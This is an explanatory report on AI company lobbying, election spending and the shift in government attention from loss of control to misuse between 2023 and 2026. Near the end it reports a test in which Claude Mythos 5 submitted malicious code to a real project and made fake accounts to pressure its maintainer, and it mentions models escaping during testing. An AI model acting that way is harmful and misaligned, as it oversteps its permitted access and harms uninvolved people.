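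Registered lobbying means paying people to contact officials directly. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) found that the three companies spent about $7.5 million on it between July and September 2026, nearly 60% more than a year earlier. The totals leave out Google, Meta and Microsoft and don't show what the lobbyists argued for.

POGO, a government watchdog, also quoted Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action, who wrongly said that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Anthropic is one of the three companies POGO discussed, and groups favouring tighter rules outspent the pro-industry super PACs in the midterms.

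Not all of their money was commercial. Gage's $44.4 million total includes two populist groups supported by teachers' unions, workers in the AI industry and Democratic donors. The largest corporate donor on that side, Anthropic, builds the same kind of product as OpenAI. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that Anthropic had barred Public First Action from spending Anthropic's money on elections. But the nonprofit passed at least $24 million to super PACs, according to Koltai's figures. Either that money came from other donors or the restriction did not cover every gift, and even a restricted gift frees up unrestricted money for campaigning.

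### The change of message in 2026

The two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, by Sledge's count, much of it on Bores's race. Fortune (2026) reported that groups supporting him spent $19 million and Leading the Future spent $8 million against him. He lost in June to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety and told both AI companies that he would not be "taking my cues from either of you". Leading the Future had stopped a candidate who wrote a safety law, but the winner was hardly friendlier.

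In August 2026, as opposition to data centres grew, Build American AI, which had about $50 million in cash, announced a campaign in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin. According to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026), the group said that new data centres "must benefit communities first" and praised the governor of Texas for making companies pay for the power and other infrastructure they use. In 2025 it had talked mainly about beating China and avoiding a patchwork of state laws. Now it was answering complaints about the industry's own conduct, though these concerned electricity bills and water rather than misuse or loss of control.

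Another group, the Innovation Council, kept to the older message. MediaPost's *Group Initiates $100M Ad Campaign Promoting Trump's AI Agenda* described its plans to promote data centres and the race with China.

The super PACs also became more cautious. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races, and campaign finance observers told him the groups had noticed the public mood. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

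### The November 2026 results

Democrats won both houses of Congress. Leading the Future lost all three of its general election races that Gage counts as competitive. The most expensive was the Senate race in South Carolina, where its super PACs spent $4.8 million on the Republican Darline Graham (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". Leading the Future did better in safe seats, and in Florida it backed the Democrat Jared Moskowitz, who beat a Republican supported by Public First's network.

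The Democrats Public First backed won, and the Republicans it backed mostly lost, with Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska an exception. All ten candidates whom the populist groups opposed in the general election also lost, but nine of them were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. The spending may have made little difference on any side.

Voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) also argues that opposition to data centres helped shape key races. In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, but the question combined the two, so the answers don't show how many were worried about AI itself. Tech Oversight counted 136 federal and governors' races with advertisements about holding technology companies to account.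 Most of the advertisements tied the companies to the cost of living or to corruption, and only some warned about the dangers of AI.

One of Public First's winning Democrats was Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53 and will now represent San Francisco in Congress.

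## Effects on government agendas and public attention

In the autumn of 2023 the American and British governments both named loss of control alongside misuse when they described the dangers of advanced AI. By the summer of 2025 the American government had left loss of control off its testing agency's list of priorities, and British ministers still mentioned it but usually put misuse first. OpenAI and Microsoft changed what they said in a similar way over the same two years. The companies may have been partly responsible for the governments' shift, but Donald Trump's election changed so much at once that their effect is hard to isolate.

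### Biden's order and the Bletchley Declaration

President Biden's executive order on AI, signed on October 30, 2023, required companies to report to the government on any "dual-use foundation model" they were developing. It relied on a law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. The Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) gives three examples of dangerous abilities that could put a model in this category: helping non-experts get CBRN weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

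Until NIST wrote its own guidance, companies also had to hand over the results of any tests they had run covering biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, using software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. Altman had suggested a test for self-replication to Senator Kennedy five months earlier. It is unclear whether he inspired the clause, since OpenAI had already reported that testers had tried to get GPT-4 to self-replicate.

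Even so, the order gave officials much more to do about misuse than about loss of control. Biden gave the Department of Homeland Security 180 days to assess how AI might help people make CBRN weapons, and told the Energy Department to build tests for nuclear, biological and chemical threats. He also commissioned a biosecurity study from the National Academies and asked for a scheme to screen orders of synthetic DNA. The order gave no agency a comparable task on AI evading human control. American policy therefore leaned towards misuse well before Trump returned to office or companies wrote their 2025 submissions.

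Two days after Biden signed his executive order on AI, 28 countries, including China, and the EU issued a nonbinding joint declaration at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the signatories traced the main risks of the most capable models to "intentional misuse or unintended issues of control". They mentioned both again when they asked developers to be open about how they would prevent harm. They were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, where misuse is easier to imagine than loss of control.

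The next day, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and several other AI companies joined some of those governments for a session on safety testing, according to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). The industry was therefore well represented at the meeting where governments gave loss of control as much prominence as misuse.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain announced an AI Safety Institute around the time of the summit. On February 14, 2025, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, explained the new name with examples of misuse, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, concluded that the institute no longer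 seemed to be looking at "AI running amok". That was a fair inference, because the press release does not mention the subject.

In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle said that the institute's scientists wanted to understand "how AI could undermine human control". He cited Bengio's report on risks that come from the models themselves, and said that losing control of advanced AI would be catastrophic and "must be avoided at all costs". Ten days later, Kyle (2025) again raised risks from the models themselves in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee, but only after several paragraphs about weapons, crime and national security.

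Kyle did drop bias and freedom of speech. His letter said that other programmes in his department were dealing with bias. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body in London, told Meyer that the government seemed to be signalling that discrimination was no longer a priority. So the change most clearly took attention away from bias, a danger that is usually neither misuse nor loss of control.

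Kyle also shifted the institute towards misuse by creating a criminal misuse team with the Home Office, and he announced no new team for loss of control. But he said in the press release that the institute's work "won't change", so the shift was partly presentational.

The government announced a partnership with Anthropic on the same day, but the deal was mainly about public services and scientific research, and nothing in it concerned which risks the institute would study. Meyer thought the new name was part of an effort to align with Trump. Britain and the United States had both just refused to sign the declaration from the Paris AI summit, where Vice President Vance had said he would talk about "AI opportunity" and not AI safety. Kyle's stated reason was that the public expected such an institute to deal with security.

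### From the US AI Safety Institute to CAISI

On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the U.S. AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST (2025) described it as industry's main point of contact with the government for testing commercial AI. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), Lutnick wanted its evaluations to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" and wanted it to look into foreign influence through adversaries' AI systems.

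The "demonstrable" standard favoured misuse regardless of lobbying, because the evidence for misuse was much stronger in 2025. Uuk and colleagues advise regulators to adjust the proof they expect to the kind of risk. They also note that some abilities, such as persuading people or self-copying, matter for both misuse and loss of control, so a single test can cover both. Lutnick's use of "such as" left CAISI room to run tests of that kind.

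Paulo Carvão, who led the Harvard study of the 2025 submissions, wrote the day after the change that the emphasis had moved from safety to secure innovation (Carvão, 2025). He also found Lutnick's language somewhat contradictory. Lutnick had promised that CAISI would uphold national security standards, but also that those standards would not limit innovators.

The institute changed less than its new name suggests. In November 2024, under Biden, it had formed a taskforce on national security risks with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the National Security Agency. The taskforce kept growing after the renaming and had members from more than ten agencies by May 2026, according to NIST. The voluntary testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic also date from the Biden administration.

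### The AI Action Plan and the comments

The White House published its AI Action Plan on July 23, 2025, four months after the companies sent in their ideas. In the opening, annotated by the Washington defence think tank CNAS (2025), the White House promises an industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance that are "ours to seize, or to lose". The plan has three pillars, covering innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security.

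IAPP compared the plan with the comments from organisations. It counted 755 of these, slightly more than IFP did. The table shows IAPP's findings beside some of the requests from companies and METR.

| Request | Result in the plan |
|---|---|
| Training workers to use AI | Granted |
| More power and data centres | Granted, with looser environmental rules than commenters had suggested |
| Cooperation between government and industry through NIST | Granted |
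| Relief from state AI laws | Partly granted, since agencies may hold back funds from states with burdensome rules |
| Guidance on AI and copyright | Absent |
| A federal privacy law | Absent |
| Safeguards for high-risk uses | Almost entirely absent |
| Work on controlling AI systems | Granted in part, as research |

The pattern mostly suits the industry. Companies got the infrastructure and light rules they had asked for, but not the federal privacy law overriding state laws that many commenters wanted. The plan also left copyright alone, although Trump spoke in favour of fair use when he launched it.

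IAPP looked for requests that were common among all 755 organisations, and it attributed the pressure on states to the White House's own agenda. But OpenAI, Google and BSA had all asked for relief from state laws. A few well-connected companies can have more influence than several hundred universities and charities, and counting how many organisations made a request doesn't measure that influence.

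The plan was also only advice. The three executive orders that Trump signed alongside it were binding on federal agencies, but they dealt with "woke AI" in government, permits for data centres, and exports of American technology, and did not address weapons, hacking or loss of control.

Although the companies had written little about control, the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* includes "Invest in AI Interpretability, Control, and Robustness Breakthroughs" among the 15 headings in its pillar on innovation. Interpretability means working out why a model produces the output it does. According to Wikipedia's *AI Action Plan*, the Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, was to run a programme on these subjects with CAISI and the National Science Foundation.

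Readers disagreed about how much the passage mattered. ARI, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, put it "at the heart" of the plan, while IAPP called it one of a few "slight nods" towards safeguards. IAPP is closer to the truth, since a research programme puts no duty on any developer. The reason for the research was also narrow. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, officials were worried about using unpredictable AI in high-stakes national security work. Much of the research would be the same if they were worried about a model escaping its developer, though, so the narrow reason may do little harm.

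In their submissions, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the Frontier Model Forum together devoted half a sentence to control. The White House later gave the subject a heading, so if the companies said so little about it to keep it off the government's agenda, they failed.

### The companies' influence and the change of president

Some of the change happened too early for the 2025 submissions to have caused it. Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, and Vance spoke in Paris on February 11. The companies submitted their comments in March, after officials had made their wishes clear.

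Advocacy from before the election is harder to rule out as an influence. Andreessen had published his essay in June 2023, and his firm's joint statement with Microsoft came out four days before the vote. Trump later used similar language. In his December 2025 order against state AI laws, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), he described Biden's policy as an "attempt to paralyze this industry". He could have picked this up from investors who supported him, but Republicans were objecting to federal regulation long before anyone lobbied them about AI.

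Many of the same companies lobbied in Washington, London and Brussels. The EU kept loss of control on its compulsory list, and Britain kept it in its institute's remit. Only the United States dropped it from its testing agency's stated priorities, after a new president who had campaigned against his predecessor's AI policy took office. This suggests that each government's politics mattered more than the industry's preferred list of dangers. The comparison is rough, because the companies may have lobbied harder in Washington, and Britain also changed governments in 2024.

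People outside the industry stressed misuse too. ARI (2025), which wants stronger safeguards, wrote in its submission that frontier models would probably be able to design devastating cyberattacks or deadly pathogens within a few years. The government would have heard a lot about terrorists and hackers even if no company had mentioned them.

Public comments may not be the best place to look for influence. In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) studied consultations on AI in Australia, Colombia and the United States. The 2024 US consultation, on open-weight models, drew 326 comments, about three quarters of them from individuals. They found little sign in any of the three countries that officials had responded to the comments, and observed that officials tend to rely on academics and business leaders with a direct interest in AI rules. A company that can meet with officials doesn't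 depend on its written comment, and meetings leave much less evidence.

The companies probably had more effect on how the government addressed AI risks than on which risks it chose to address. Lutnick's list of risks closely resembles the one the Frontier Model Forum sent to the White House, but it also resembles Biden's. The change under Trump was that developers no longer had to report anything. CAISI's agreements with them were voluntary, as the Forum, OpenAI and Google had all wanted.

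### Counting influence in the news

The most systematic attempt to measure the industry's influence on AI rules is *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, a peer-reviewed paper by Birhane, Angius and colleagues from June 2026. Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains so much influence over its regulators that they work in its interest. The team listed 27 mechanisms that can lead to it, such as lobbying, political donations, sponsored research and hiring former officials, and looked for them in 100 news articles.

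The team picked 25 articles at random from 100 that researchers had collected on regulation and industry influence. The other 75 were Reuters stories from around the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France, all held between 2023 and 2025. Two people read each article separately and then resolved any disagreements.

They found 249 instances of the mechanisms, and only 11 articles had none. The two most common categories were influence over public debate and knowledge, and "elusion of law", which covers breaking laws or stretching their meaning. About half the articles also contained an argument justifying the industry's position. The most frequent, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 articles, and complaints about red tape appeared in 15. Appeals to the national interest, such as warnings about falling behind in the AI race,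 came next.

None of the 11 recurring arguments is about which danger of AI deserves attention. This fits the submissions and the advertising, where companies talked about costs and China more than about any danger. It does not support the idea that the industry's main tactic was to replace loss of control with misuse, though the team was not looking for such an argument and might have coded it under another category.

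The numbers also depend heavily on the choice of articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the researchers' own collection and in 3% of the Reuters stories. Lobbying certainly took place around all four events, so the 3% measures how often Reuters wrote about it. The numbers also depend heavily on the two readers' judgement. Before discussion, they chose identical mechanisms for only 21 articles and had none in common for 35. Elusion of law is also an awkward category, since a company that breaches copyright has not necessarily influenced any regulator.

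The mechanism "government adopting industry framing" bears most directly on whether companies changed how officials saw AI. An article can show that a minister and a company are making the same argument, but it will rarely show whether the minister got it from the company, already believed it, or heard it from an economist.

Coding news stories can show who was making an argument and roughly how often one outlet reported it. Showing an effect on policy would take different evidence, such as successive drafts of a rule and the dates of companies' meetings with its drafters. The research team accepts this and calls its study descriptive. In the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*, the researchers say they cannot draw a causal link between attempts at capture and citizens losing their say, but that one "certainly seems to hint at" the other. This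 is modest support for their conclusion that policymakers should treat capture as an emergency.

### Extinction warnings and everyday worries

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested Emily Bender's complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. In three online experiments, 10,800 participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits.

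The headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms such as bias, which concerned them much more to begin with. For ordinary readers, then, the theory that talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms looks wrong, at least in the short run.

Talk of existential risk could still distract governments from AI's immediate harms. A person can worry about two things at once, but a Senate hearing lasts a few hours and a testing agency has a fixed budget. Hoes and Gilardi studied the public, and reading a headline in a survey is a much weaker experience than years of news coverage. Settling the question for governments would require studying how legislators and officials spend their time.

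Warnings of extinction also seem bad at getting people to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, November 2025) tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. In each of 15 questions, participants chose the most and least compelling of four messages.

Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction came in the middle and appealed most to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last in most groups. Adults under 25 ranked it slightly higher, at fourth of the six.

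This evidence suggests that a campaigner who wanted to alarm voters would do better warning of bioweapons than of human extinction, and better still warning of unemployment. The industry's advertising had already turned to jobs, but it promised to protect them.

The team offers three reasons for the poor result: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and have no personal experience to connect with a machine takeover. In support, the team notes that searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero until late August 2025, when the news covered teenagers who had killed themselves after talking to chatbots. These explanations are plausible, but the message test cannot distinguish between them.

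There are other reasons for caution. The authors work for organisations that campaign or advise on AI and other causes, and they wanted to find out what would mobilise people. With only three messages per theme, one badly worded message can lower a whole theme's ranking, which the team says happened to mental health. The method also makes people choose between messages, so a message can come last even if people find it fairly convincing. The paper cites polls in which about 60% of people said they were concerned about losing control of AI, but they didn't put it near the top of their list.

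Trippenbach and colleagues argue that elites and institutions mostly decide policy on subjects voters care little about. Few voters would have punished a government for leaving loss of control off an agency's list in 2025, so officials were free to follow their own views or those of the companies lobbying them.

### Control returns to the agenda in 2026

American policy focused further on AI-assisted hacking in the first half of 2026. On June 2 Trump signed an order on advanced AI and security that directed prosecutors to concentrate on such hacking. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that officials would use classified tests of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks to decide which models the order covered. Companies could choose to give the government up to 30 days to examine a model before releasing it to trusted partners.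 The Research Service saw a continuing "apparent shift" from AI safety to AI security, and warned that a voluntary scheme would leave gaps if major developers stayed out.

Three days later Trump signed a memorandum telling national security agencies to make sure the AI systems they adopted were "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". As in the Action Plan, control meant that a system would do its job for the government.

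The Hugging Face break-in that July exposed a different gap, because a review shortly before release would have come too late to stop models that escaped during testing. By late 2026 NIST had published advice on preparing for incidents during training and evaluation. NIST's AI center had by then been renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST's official description of the center still listed cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons first.

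Britain's institute had its own incident in July 2026, when, during a hacking test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute had left the model's internet access on and its cyber safeguards off, and said that no harm resulted. It described the incident that October in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. When staff replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person, it attacked just as often.

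The test was meant to measure a skill that criminals might misuse, but it produced evidence about loss of control. This is the best argument that a security institute will end up studying both dangers, whatever it is called. It also shows how such tests can go wrong, since the government's own evaluators had not expected the model to attack a stranger's project.

The European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in the autumn how they contained and tested their models, according to The Next Web. On December 4 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly before the end of the month. The EU's code already listed loss of control among the risks developers should assess, so officials had an existing text to rely on. But some lawyers argue that the AI Act exempts research, and that a company's internal tests count as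 research. If they are right, the Commission may have no power over the kind of test in which the models escaped.

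## Competing explanations for the emphasis

AI companies rarely explain why they warned an official about one danger and left out another, so outsiders have to infer the reason from who gave the warning, who heard it, when, and what the company asked for. At least six explanations could account for the stress on misuse, though some critics think the industry did nearly the opposite and promoted fears of extinction.

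### Misuse moves the blame

Most people blame the criminal when a criminal uses a product to do harm, but they ask whether the manufacturer is at fault when a product causes harm that nobody wanted. A company worried about lawsuits and new legal duties therefore benefits when officials think mainly about criminals. If this explains the emphasis on misuse, we would expect companies to resist liability for what their users do and to say little about harms that result from their own decisions.

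Manufacturers in other industries have stressed misuse of their products for decades. *Corporate practices and health*, a paper on how companies influence public health, reports that car makers fended off stricter rules by arguing that the driver was the problem. They made this argument in disputes over seat belts, airbags and speed limits.

The packaging industry did the same with litter. In 1951 two makers of cans and bottles founded Keep America Beautiful, an anti-litter group that Coca-Cola later joined. Dunaway (2015) recounts in *Seeing Green* how the group's campaign admitted that more and more products came in disposable containers but named "individual thoughtlessness" as the main cause of litter. Around the first Earth Day in 1970, protesters took empty bottles to soft-drink plants and blamed the manufacturers. The group then widened its message from litter to pollution, and an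 executive at its advertising agency said the aim was to show that "polluters are people". The companies behind the group did not publicise their part in it.

Tobacco companies preferred the phrase "freedom of choice". Friedman, Cheyne and colleagues (2015) found in *Tobacco industry use of personal responsibility rhetoric in public relations and litigation* that companies used it to appeal to liberty in public relations and to argue in court that people who chose to smoke were solely to blame for their injuries.

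Alcohol companies often use the word "misuse" itself. *Corporate social responsibility, policy framing and strategic marketing*, a study of the industry's social media in Uganda, counted 201 instances that blamed harm on misuse by irresponsible drinkers. Cook, Anderson-Luxford and colleagues (2025), in *An analysis of framing mechanisms used in alcohol industry submissions*, examined ten submissions to an Australian parliamentary inquiry and found a sustained focus on individual responsibility, but few open attempts to shift blame. Most of those attempts concerned illicit alcohol, which four submissions raised as a problem. This resembles AI companies' warnings about Chinese models, because in both cases a legal business points to a less regulated supplier.

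The opioid industry went furthest in blaming people who misused its products. *Pills and the damage done* quotes a history of the epidemic in which a member of the Sackler family, owners of OxyContin's maker, proposed to "hammer on the abusers in every way possible".

These comparisons have a weakness. A smoker who gets cancer has used the cigarette as its maker intended, so blaming the smoker was mostly a way to avoid discussing the cigarette. But a hacker who uses a chatbot to extort money from a hospital is a criminal with real victims, and a company that says so is telling the truth. Campaigners also choose their frames. *Why media representations of corporations matter for public health policy*, a review of media studies, found that public health advocates blamed companies about as consistently as companies blamed individuals.

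The tobacco comparison is more useful for liability. Google asked the White House in 2025 not to make developers responsible for their customers' misuse, much as tobacco companies asked courts to hold smokers responsible. But AI companies have not put all the responsibility on users. *What is Safety?* (De, Lima and Zou, 2026) examines 75 documents from the websites of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which describe safety as a duty shared with users and governments and leave it vague who would answer for actual harm. Yet Google also placed developers "at the frontline of defense from bad actors".

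Annual reports and similar documents give mixed support to the idea that companies wanted to avoid blame. Saeri and colleagues compared what the world's 100 largest listed companies disclosed with the opinions of 272 experts on AI risk. Two of the five risks that the experts judged most severe were companies racing to deploy AI at the expense of safety, and power concentrating in those who control advanced AI. Both implicate the companies, and none of the 100 acknowledged either. However, most of the general-purpose AI developers among them acknowledged discrimination, which is usually a fault in the product. A company that only wanted to avoid blame would have said less about discrimination.

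### Misuse has remedies that let sales continue

Companies can limit misuse by filtering answers and banning accounts while they keep selling their models. De and colleagues describe measures against misuse, including Clio, an Anthropic system that searches large numbers of conversations for coordinated misuse that no single conversation would reveal. Worry about loss of control can lead to more disruptive demands, such as delaying a model, halting its training or switching it off.

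Suppose, using invented figures, that a company has $10 billion a year in AI sales. A filter that took 0.5% of sales would cost it $50 million a year. Stopping all sales for six weeks would defer 6/52 of its annual sales, or about $1.15 billion, 23 times as much.

That comparison exaggerates the difference, because a deferred sale is not necessarily lost. If every customer waited, the company would lose little more than six weeks' interest on the deferred revenue. The delay would cost as much as a year of the filter if about 4% of the deferred sales went permanently to a competitor. A delay also usually affects only a new model, while the company keeps selling the old one. If the new model would have raised sales by 10%, a six-week delay would defer only about $115 million. The cost of waiting therefore depends largely on what rivals do in the meantime, which may be why companies so often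 mention China when they argue against delay.

If this explanation is right, companies will accept rules that don't affect sales and fight rules that could interrupt sales, whichever danger the rules address. The California bills fit this pattern well. Most of the industry opposed SB 1047, which could have stopped a release, while Anthropic endorsed SB 53, which names loss of control but does not forbid any releases.

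Commercial interest explains the remedies companies favored better than it explains why they stressed misuse over loss of control. Some measures against loss of control cost little, such as checking that a test environment has no internet connection. Companies could have talked about these without risking sales.

### Misuse is easier to measure

A tester can ask a model a hundred questions about pathogens and count how many it answers. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2022 experiment in which researchers had an AI system for designing medicines generate thousands of potential chemical weapons. By contrast, Saeri and colleagues point out that many AI risks have not yet materialised, so nobody can calculate how often they occur. Even where incidents have happened, AI changes so fast that past cases are a poor guide.

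On this explanation, companies warn about misuse because they have evidence to support the warning. If it is right, we would expect them to hold every danger to the same standard, and to talk more about loss of control as the evidence for it improves.

A demand for evidence can also be a tactic. In the Australian alcohol inquiry, a trade association commissioned a consultancy to review four reports by public health groups. The consultancy said the groups should withdraw the reports, partly because they relied on unrepresentative samples. Cook and colleagues note that the association also cited a partly industry-funded study with a similar weakness. That study concluded that social drinking may have the same effect as laughing, singing or dancing.

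The eight trade groups that wrote against SB 1047 were more consistent than the frontier developers, since they dismissed the bill's weapons harms as well as the existential threat. If the developers had ranked dangers by evidence of harm already done, their submissions would have put fraud and discrimination far ahead of biological weapons. They could reply that they also considered severity, which is reasonable but is a different explanation.

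### Security officials respond to weapons and China

American agencies had budgets and staff for dealing with weapons and foreign enemies, but none had a comparable responsibility for AI systems that escape control. A lobbyist who wants a meeting, a government contract or relief from state laws has good reason to talk about the subjects that officials already work on. If this incentive explains the emphasis on misuse, a company's emphasis should change with its audience and with the government in power.

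*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites Facebook founder Mark Zuckerberg's talking points for a 2018 Senate hearing, which called American technology companies a "key asset" and warned that breaking them up would strengthen Chinese ones. That argument had nothing to do with AI safety, and companies could reuse it against almost any regulation. The paper also describes Anthropic's leaders arguing that a pause in American AI development would hand power to "adversaries who do not share our values".

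METR and Mark Beall both raised loss of control in Washington in 2025 despite the pressure, though they had less at stake than a company would.

### Misuse arguments favour closed models

Warnings about misuse make closed models look safer, because their developers can still ban customers. Such warnings may also lead to rules that open-weight developers cannot meet. Warnings about loss of control give closed developers no such advantage, since they train the most capable models and would probably face the danger first.

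If competition between closed and open-weight developers explains the emphasis, we would expect closed developers to stress misuse and name their open-weight rivals, and open-weight developers to play misuse down. Anthropic and OpenAI both complained to the White House about DeepSeek, and Meta defended open models without mentioning the misuse of its own models.

Andreessen Horowitz does not fit the explanation that closed developers stressed misuse to restrict open-weight competitors. The firm defends open-weight models, yet it has stressed misuse more single-mindedly than any closed developer, and it did so to argue against rules on developers. The Frontier Model Forum also fits poorly, because its common position was about weapons and hacking even though its members include Meta, which releases open-weight models.

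### Executives may believe what they say

Amodei told the Senate in 2023 that he expected large-scale misuse before dangerous autonomous systems, which would be reason enough to stress misuse. The experts whom Saeri and colleagues cite partly agree. They put weapons and cyberattacks among the five most severe risks for 2025 to 2030, but not misalignment. However, the five also included a category called dangerous capabilities, which covers deception and self-copying as well as help with weapons.

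The earliest statements by some of the people involved, however, were about losing control of AI. Elon Musk called AI "our biggest existential threat" in 2014, and Altman wrote about indifferent superhuman machines in 2015. Both were speaking before they helped to found OpenAI, so neither had an AI product to promote. If Altman had simply told officials about his worst fear in later years, he would have talked about loss of control more than he did.

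If the emphasis reflected sincere belief, each company would tell every audience roughly the same thing and change its message only when the evidence changed. Companies whose leaders disagreed would also have different messages. Meta, where Yann LeCun was publicly sceptical of loss-of-control risk, fits this second prediction.

### The opposite thesis

Some critics argue that talk of extinction is the industry's real strategy. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, an article for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril (2026) compares AI companies with cigarette makers, who responded to evidence that smoking was harmful by asking for more research, and with nuclear companies, which played down the danger of accidents. He argues that AI executives exaggerate future dangers so that present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes look small,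 and so that only the makers of AI seem able to control it.

His main example is Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. In September 2023 she repeated the extinction statement that the AI executives had signed, and moments later she praised the voluntary rules that companies had designed in the United States. He writes that within months she was pushing to weaken the EU's AI Act.

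Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, list several ways in which the fear of extinction could pay:

- It makes a company's technology sound powerful, which helps with publicity, recruitment and investment.
- It gives executives a leading role in discussions about regulation.
- It can produce complicated rules that large companies can afford and small ones can't.
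- It lets a company call for regulation of some future machine while avoiding rules on the products it already sells.
- It draws attention away from copyright and surveillance.

The list explains how companies might benefit but does not show that they do. Elsewhere in the paper, Bristow and colleagues describe whether AI companies gain from existential fears as a question on which people disagree.

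*AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) reviews 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. It states that powerful companies hype artificial general intelligence to raise their own value, but only one of the 81 papers explicitly addressed the strategic interests of large technology companies, so the review offers little evidence on that point. It also states that Vice President Vance's ties to the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen moved existential risk to the centre of American policy. This is hard to reconcile with Andreessen's and Vance's public dismissals of worries about AI safety.

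Many people who voice these fears have nothing to sell. Swoboda and colleagues point out that academics, politicians and philanthropists also signed the 2023 extinction statement. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, left Google that year mainly so he could criticise the company freely. Swoboda and colleagues add that ChatGPT's success explains the rush of investment more simply than fear does, and that frightening the public is a risky way to avoid regulation. They also cite a 2024 complaint in which OpenAI whistleblowers alleged that the company's agreements kept employees from warning regulators. A company that wanted to spread alarm would hardly restrict such warnings, though it might want to control who gave them.

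Risto Uuk, one of the team, works at the Future of Life Institute, so this defence isn't disinterested either. It shows that AI companies did not invent the fear, but they may still have gained by repeating it. Bristow and colleagues think that well-meaning academics may unintentionally serve corporate interests.

Kayser-Bril's contrast with tobacco also doesn't hold for an actual bill, SB 1047, because the industry's objections to it came very close to asking for more research. The disclosure figures don't fit his account either. If companies used future dangers to hide present ones, developers' reports should cover misalignment more than discrimination, but they cover it far less.

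The two theses partly overlap, however. Swoboda and colleagues describe two routes to extinction, one through accidents and misuse and the other through AI systems with goals of their own. An executive who warns about an AI-designed plague is stressing misuse and may also be promoting fear of extinction. Such a warning can draw attention away from both discrimination and loss of control.

### What each explanation predicts

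The table sets out what each explanation leads one to expect, so that the predictions can be compared with what companies did.

| Explanation | Between companies | Between audiences | Over the years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding blame | All developers stress misuse | Most silence on control where it could create liability | Steady |
| Protecting sales | Companies with the most to lose resist delays hardest | Misuse wherever officials discuss remedies | Steady, or stronger as sales grow |
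| Better evidence | Little difference | Little difference | Loss of control rises as evidence improves |
| Security officials' interests | Little difference among those lobbying Washington | Weapons and China for security officials, other subjects elsewhere | Changes with the government |
| Rivalry with open models | Closed developers stress misuse, open ones don't | Strongest where officials discuss open models | Grows as open rivals improve |
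| Sincere belief | Follows the leaders' views | Little difference | Changes only with evidence |
| Extinction as strategy | Leading developers stress extinction | Strongest for regulators and investors | Peaks when rules on present harms are near |

### Differences between companies

Anthropic discussed loss of control more than OpenAI or Google did in Washington, although all three faced similar legal risks and had similar evidence. A desire to avoid blame cannot explain that difference. The beliefs of Anthropic's leaders might explain it, but so might the company's wish to be known as the careful AI company.

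Naver is a useful comparison because its main business is in South Korea. Its safety framework, as Stelling and colleagues quote it, describes loss of control as the "severe disempowerment of the human species" and gives it the same standing as misuse. One would expect this if pressure from American security officials narrowed the other companies' warnings. But the evidence comes from only one company, and from a safety framework rather than a lobbying letter.

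IBM and Nvidia fit the belief explanation reasonably well, since executives at both dismissed uncontrollable AI openly. The dismissal also suited their businesses.

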